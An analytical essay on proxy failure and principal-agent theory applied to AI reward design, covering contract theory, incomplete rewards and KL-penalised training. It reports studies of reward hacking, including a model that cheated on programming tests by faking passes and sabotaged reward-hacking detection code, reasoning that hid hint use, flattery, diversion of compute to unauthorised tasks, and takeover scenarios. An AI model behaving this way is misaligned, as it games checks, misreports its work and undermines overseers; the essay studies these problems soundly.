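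Suppose a dose brings 10 units of pleasure and, two days later, 15 units of harm, and a person discounts each by dividing it by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Ten days before the dose, the pleasure counts for 0.91 and the harm for 1.15, so the person plans to refuse. On the day itself, the pleasure counts for 10 and the harm for 5, so the person takes the drug. The plan and the later choice reflect different preferences, and someone has to decide which one is the goal.

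Becker later worked with Rayo on a model that separates proxy from goal. In it, happiness guides people towards food and other things that helped their ancestors to reproduce, but this guidance can fail in a new environment.

### Control theory as an alternative

In a commentary on John and colleagues, Pernu argues that a general theory of proxy failure should use the terms of *adaptive control* instead of agents and goals. Adaptive control is a branch of engineering that deals with controllers that adjust to changing conditions. A controller receives a signal about a target system and acts to steer that system. Proxy failure occurs when the target changes in response to the controller, so that the signal no longer represents what the controller needs.

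Control theory suits the brain in some ways, because a controller needs no preferences and the theory describes change over time. Suppose a dopamine signal equals stimulation multiplied by sensitivity, and the brain adjusts sensitivity to keep the signal at 10. With a natural stimulation of 10, sensitivity is 1. A drug that adds 10 to stimulation doubles the signal to 20 at first, but sensitivity then falls to 0.5 and the signal returns to 10. The user has developed a tolerance and now needs a dose of 30 to raise the signal to 20 again. Without the drug, the signal drops to 5, which resembles withdrawal. The keystroke model can't produce this pattern, and Redish lists tolerance and withdrawal among the effects the basic learning model leaves out.

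John and colleagues call Pernu's proposal an excellent research programme but deny that it avoids goals. A controller needs a target state, such as the 10 in this example, and they regard a target state as a goal. This seems right. Contract theory was also built to work out how strongly to reward an imperfect measure when the agent weighs reward against effort, and control theory gives no general answer to that question. Control theory therefore looks more like a useful addition for cases without such agents than a replacement for contract theory.

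The choice of vocabulary also leaves open whose goal counts. Pernu observes that an addiction is a success from the dopamine system's perspective, and proposes judging such cases from the perspective of the larger system that contains both controller and target, which for a drug user is the whole person. John and colleagues reply that the larger system's perspective is not always the right one. A market contains its customers, and selling them something addictive may raise profits, but the customers' goals should arguably come first.

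## AI systems trained on an imperfect reward

Developers often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score, or *reward*, is a proxy for what the developers want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to drive in circles, collecting points from targets, and never finished the race. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. Unlike dopamine, this reward has a designer, who could in principle use contract theory to choose it.

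### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied contract theory to this problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would specify the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify every fact. Designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise them to look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

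Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests weakening the reward for an easily measured task when it competes with one that is hard to measure. A self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving, just as a weaker bonus for test scores may produce better teaching.

Law and custom also fill gaps in human contracts. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it, because they expect that breaking it would make them pay for the damage, lose their good reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for carrying the boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need some way to draw on such norms. Today's language models can readily explain why nobody wants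 a broken vase, but that knowledge helps only if training doesn't reward the models for ignoring it.

### What happens to whatever the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an incomplete reward mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible level. Because the attributes draw on the same limited resources, the system eventually has to reduce some to increase others.

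One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises the two rewarded attributes together while lowering the other two together.

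| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward and the goal rise together at first because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the goal falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a state with the highest possible reward, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lower bound. If diversity were still above zero, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise revenue, and earn more reward. This is a pure case of effort substitution, because the reward doesn't depend on the omitted attributes at all.

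That need not be harmful, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of the goal, the set of states within the resource limit that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below that level. This tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute brings less benefit, or uses more resources, than the last. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the goal below any given level.

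Changing the reward along the way can prevent the harm. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right things to reward at the start because they are the scarcest. At the midpoint, all four attributes are equally valuable at the margin, and the designers should stop. The system must also avoid wasting resources or changing the world faster than people can react.

### Neth's replacement conditions

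The philosopher Sven Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a world with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The goal is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can be negative, and the resource limit is

2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. The goal, which is the sum of the two, therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether the system does harm. It implies only that harm would follow if beauty could fall far enough below zero.

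The Compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any goal with a worst possible value. If we relabel the value of every state on a scale from 0 to 1 and keep the states in the same order, the system makes the same choices, but Compactness now fails.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
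- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than today's.

Maximising the proxy can never lead to the best state under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it eventually leads to a worse state than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds in the two-attribute world if that world starts with 3 of each attribute, but not if it starts with 2. Whether Actual Balance holds depends only on how the states are ranked, so changing their values without changing the ranking makes no difference.

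These conditions are clearer than Compactness, but Actual Balance still misses some harmful cases. In the recommendation example, the goal falls from 16 to 14.1, yet Actual Balance does not hold, because a site with no diversity and 5.8 of everything else would score 17.3, which is better than the starting point. The same is true of a site with no well-being. The harm comes from losing both at once. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their lower bounds be worse than today's. That is enough to guarantee eventual harm, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem.

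Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the final state with the best possible one, and *actual proxy loss* compares it with the starting point. In the recommendation example they are 5.9 and 1.9, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 to find out the true goal and maximise that instead. None of these results shows how quickly a proxy fails, so one could work well for years before it did. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising the proxy when things get worse, which requires some way to detect the decline.

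### The typist's equation again

A common form of training leads to the same equation as the keystroke model. Before this training, a language model produces some answers more often than others. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from these frequencies, because training too far towards the reward may produce strange text that happens to score well.

Let a vector *x* describe an answer, with *x*₁ for useful detail and *x*₂ for padding, both measured from the starting average. Suppose the starting answers follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each direction, so that the probability of *x* is proportional to exp(−|*x*|²/2). The reward is *g*·*x*. Training maximises

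average reward − β × divergence,

where β is the size of the penalty and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of *x* is therefore proportional to

exp(−|*x*|²/2 + *g*·*x*/β),

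which, apart from a constant factor, equals exp(−|*x* − *g*/β|²/2). This is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to *g*/β.

The typist's effort was *a* = *bg*, so the two results are identical if *b* = 1/β. Halving the penalty then has the same effect as doubling the bonus. The results match because moving the centre by *m* produces a divergence of |*m*|²/2, which has the same form as the typist's cost of effort. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) likewise treats the language model as the agent in a principal-agent problem, with a related penalty built into the model's response.

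If the starting answers instead have covariance matrix Σ, the shift is Σ*g*/β, which is the breeder's equation. For instance, if a model's more detailed answers tend to be less accurate, rewarding detail lowers accuracy, much as selecting hens for the number of eggs each laid made them worse cage-mates.

The same rule applies to actions the designer never thought of. Suppose one in a million of the model's initial answers cheats and scores 1 point more than any other answer. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and cheating makes up 2 per cent of answers. Halving the penalty to β = 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰, or about 485 million, and cheating makes up 99.8 per cent. In practice, however, training uses a limited sample of answers, which may never include one this rare.

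### How training differs from employment

The employer has to pay the typist for tiring effort, but no one has to be paid for the penalty on divergence, which is only a term in a formula. With the typist's numbers, *f* = (3, 0) and *g* = (3, 4), the goal improves by 9/β. The improvement keeps growing as β shrinks, whereas the employer lost money on any bonus above 0.72. The linear model therefore implies the same all-or-nothing advice for developers as for breeders.

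The model can explain why too much optimisation does harm only with a further assumption, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource limit. Another option is to assume that unusual answers are bad in themselves. If users lose |*x*|²/2 from each answer, the goal changes by 9/β − 12.5/β². The best penalty β is then about 2.8, and any penalty below about 1.4 leaves users worse off than before training. These results match the typist's, but only because divergence now harms users.

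An AI system also receives no wage and cannot turn down the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea of agency costs to AI agents but says that the usual remedy, incentive pay, "has no purchase" on them. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, think the missing wage matters little for the models, because computing power or another resource the system can use might replace it. However, the system's inability to refuse the job removes one limit on incentives, since a developer can make β as small as it likes without anyone's consent.

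Finally, training is closer to breeding than to employment in that it changes a system's dispositions as well as its choices. The typist responds only to the current bonus, but a model keeps its new centre at *g*/β after the rewards stop. If developers use that model as the starting point for a second round with the same reward and penalty, the centre moves to 2*g*/β.

### Reward hacking in language models

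Neth cites experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model in six artificial settings that rewarded a wrong answer and included a hint pointing to it. The model learned to pick that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings its written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The results show that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal reward hacking. They don't show how often hacking occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers built these loopholes to be easy to find.

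Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train earlier models. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that all tests had passed. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

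*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a more general strategy of exploiting the evaluator. The multitask model can explain the cheating itself, which raises the proxy without advancing the goal, but not its spread to other behaviour. In the keystroke model, for example, learning to tap useless keys does not lead a typist to steal from the office. Covariances in Σ between cheating and sabotage could represent the spread, but this would count as a prediction only if someone had measured them beforehand.

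### Multitask theory applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model directly. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation and the principal's true goal. Let λ be the share of the evaluation in this mixture, *wᵢ* the true importance of dimension *i*, and *rᵢ* its weight in the evaluation. The agent acts as if the importance of a measured dimension were

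λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ*,

and that of an unmeasured dimension only (1 − λ)*wᵢ*. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and generally get less. They don't necessarily fall to their minimum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the agent has partly absorbed the true goal.

Dividing the first expression by *wᵢ* gives Wang and Huang's *distortion index*. Developers can often calculate *rᵢ* from the reward model, the program that produces the scores, whereas employers rarely know so much about their performance measures. Developers could therefore estimate the index before releasing a system. For example, a reward model that gives too much weight to pleasing users should lead the system to flatter them.

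A measured dimension can get too little effort even when its index is above 1, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. Suppose three dimensions are equally important, with *w* = 1 for each, and quality on each is the square root of effort. The evaluation gives weights of 6 and 2 to the first two and ignores the third, and λ is 0.5. The indices are then 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5. With 3 units of effort to divide, the ideal is 1 each, but the agent puts in about 2.49, 0.46 and 0.05. The second dimension gets too little effort because the first takes so much of the total. The index ranks these dimensions correctly, but the threshold between too much and too little effort depends on all of them.

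Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, and each pair may interact in a way that needs its own test. If the testing budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of pairs tested shrinks towards zero. They argue that a single test of the final result would not cover all the interactions, because a single score controls only one direction of behaviour. But the typist's two keystroke counters combined into a single score without distortion, so the number of scores matters less than the angle between score and goal. They propose comparing the same model with larger and smaller sets of tools, which would be a good test of their argument.

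Pinter models a similar choice within an economy. Each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, and its objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from that task. Suppose the last unit of useful work adds 2 to expected profit, while a unit diverted to the other task adds 10/(1 + *d*) to the score, where *d* is the amount already diverted. The agent stops diverting at *d* = 4, where the two gains are equal. If many agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable. If it now adds 2.5 per unit, diversion falls to 3. But diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that would destroy part of the economy's output. If this risk lowers the expected profit per unit to 1, diversion rises to 9.

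Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion. This is very weak evidence about real AI agents. Prices also stop restraining the agent if its objective gives no weight to the firm's profit.

### Whether more capable agents cause larger losses

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future where powerful AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people lose control over where society is going. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing in the large literature on agency problems supports this fear. He thinks losses from imperfect agents should grow roughly in proportion to the value of what the agents do. Most economic models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest.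 He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers.

The keystroke model supports Hanson as long as the list of tasks stays the same. Suppose a typist is *k* times as capable, so that any amount of effort costs the typist 1/*k* as much. The typist then does *k* times as much of everything, and the employer's net value is *k*(9*b* − 12.5*b*²). Doubling *k* doubles both the gain from a sensible bonus and the loss from an excessive one, but the best bonus is still 0.36.

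A more capable agent can also find new tasks. Suppose the typist discovers a way to damage the company's records, and each unit of effort spent on it adds 8 keystrokes and subtracts 2 from the goal. Now *f*·*g* = 9 − 16 = −7, so any bonus does harm. An employer who knows about the new task stops paying the bonus and loses only the earlier profit of 1.62, but one who doesn't know keeps *b* at 0.36 and ends up with a net value of −8.3.

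Carlier and Davidson note that most agency models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the agent cannot surprise the principal in the way many AI researchers fear. After an extensive search that included talking to contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The modest losses in economic models are therefore weak evidence about how much a principal would lose when the agent is far more capable.

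They also doubt that new models would help much, because once a modeller assumes that the principal is unaware of a harmful action, the harm follows almost immediately. A commenter objected that ordinary employers are often unaware of such actions too, and that simple models can still be useful. Both points seem right. The typist calculation shows how much the principal loses by not knowing about a particular task, but not whether such a task exists.

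Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Hanson took Christiano to predict enormous *agency rents*, the extra gains agents make because principals cannot see everything the agents know and do. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents until they had more influence than people, and that the worst harm would come from how the systems used that influence. Agency theory covers the size of the rents but not what agents later do with them.

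Most agency models assume that courts enforce contracts, but Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might not be able to control advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to a contract. Their answer holds only if people notice the problem while they can still switch the systems off.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that beyond some level of capability an agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so that further gains in capability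 could leave the principal worse off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), however, formalizes how a somewhat misaligned agent may still be worth using if its abilities open up better opportunities than the principal would have alone.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, extends Hanson's optimism to the extreme case of an AI system far stronger than humanity that gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot move to a rival system, and the system is short-sighted. A patient system would take only part of what people produce, as a ruler who expects to stay in power does, because taking everything would leave less to take later. But that restraint lasts only while people are worth more to the system as producers than the land, energy and materials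 they use.
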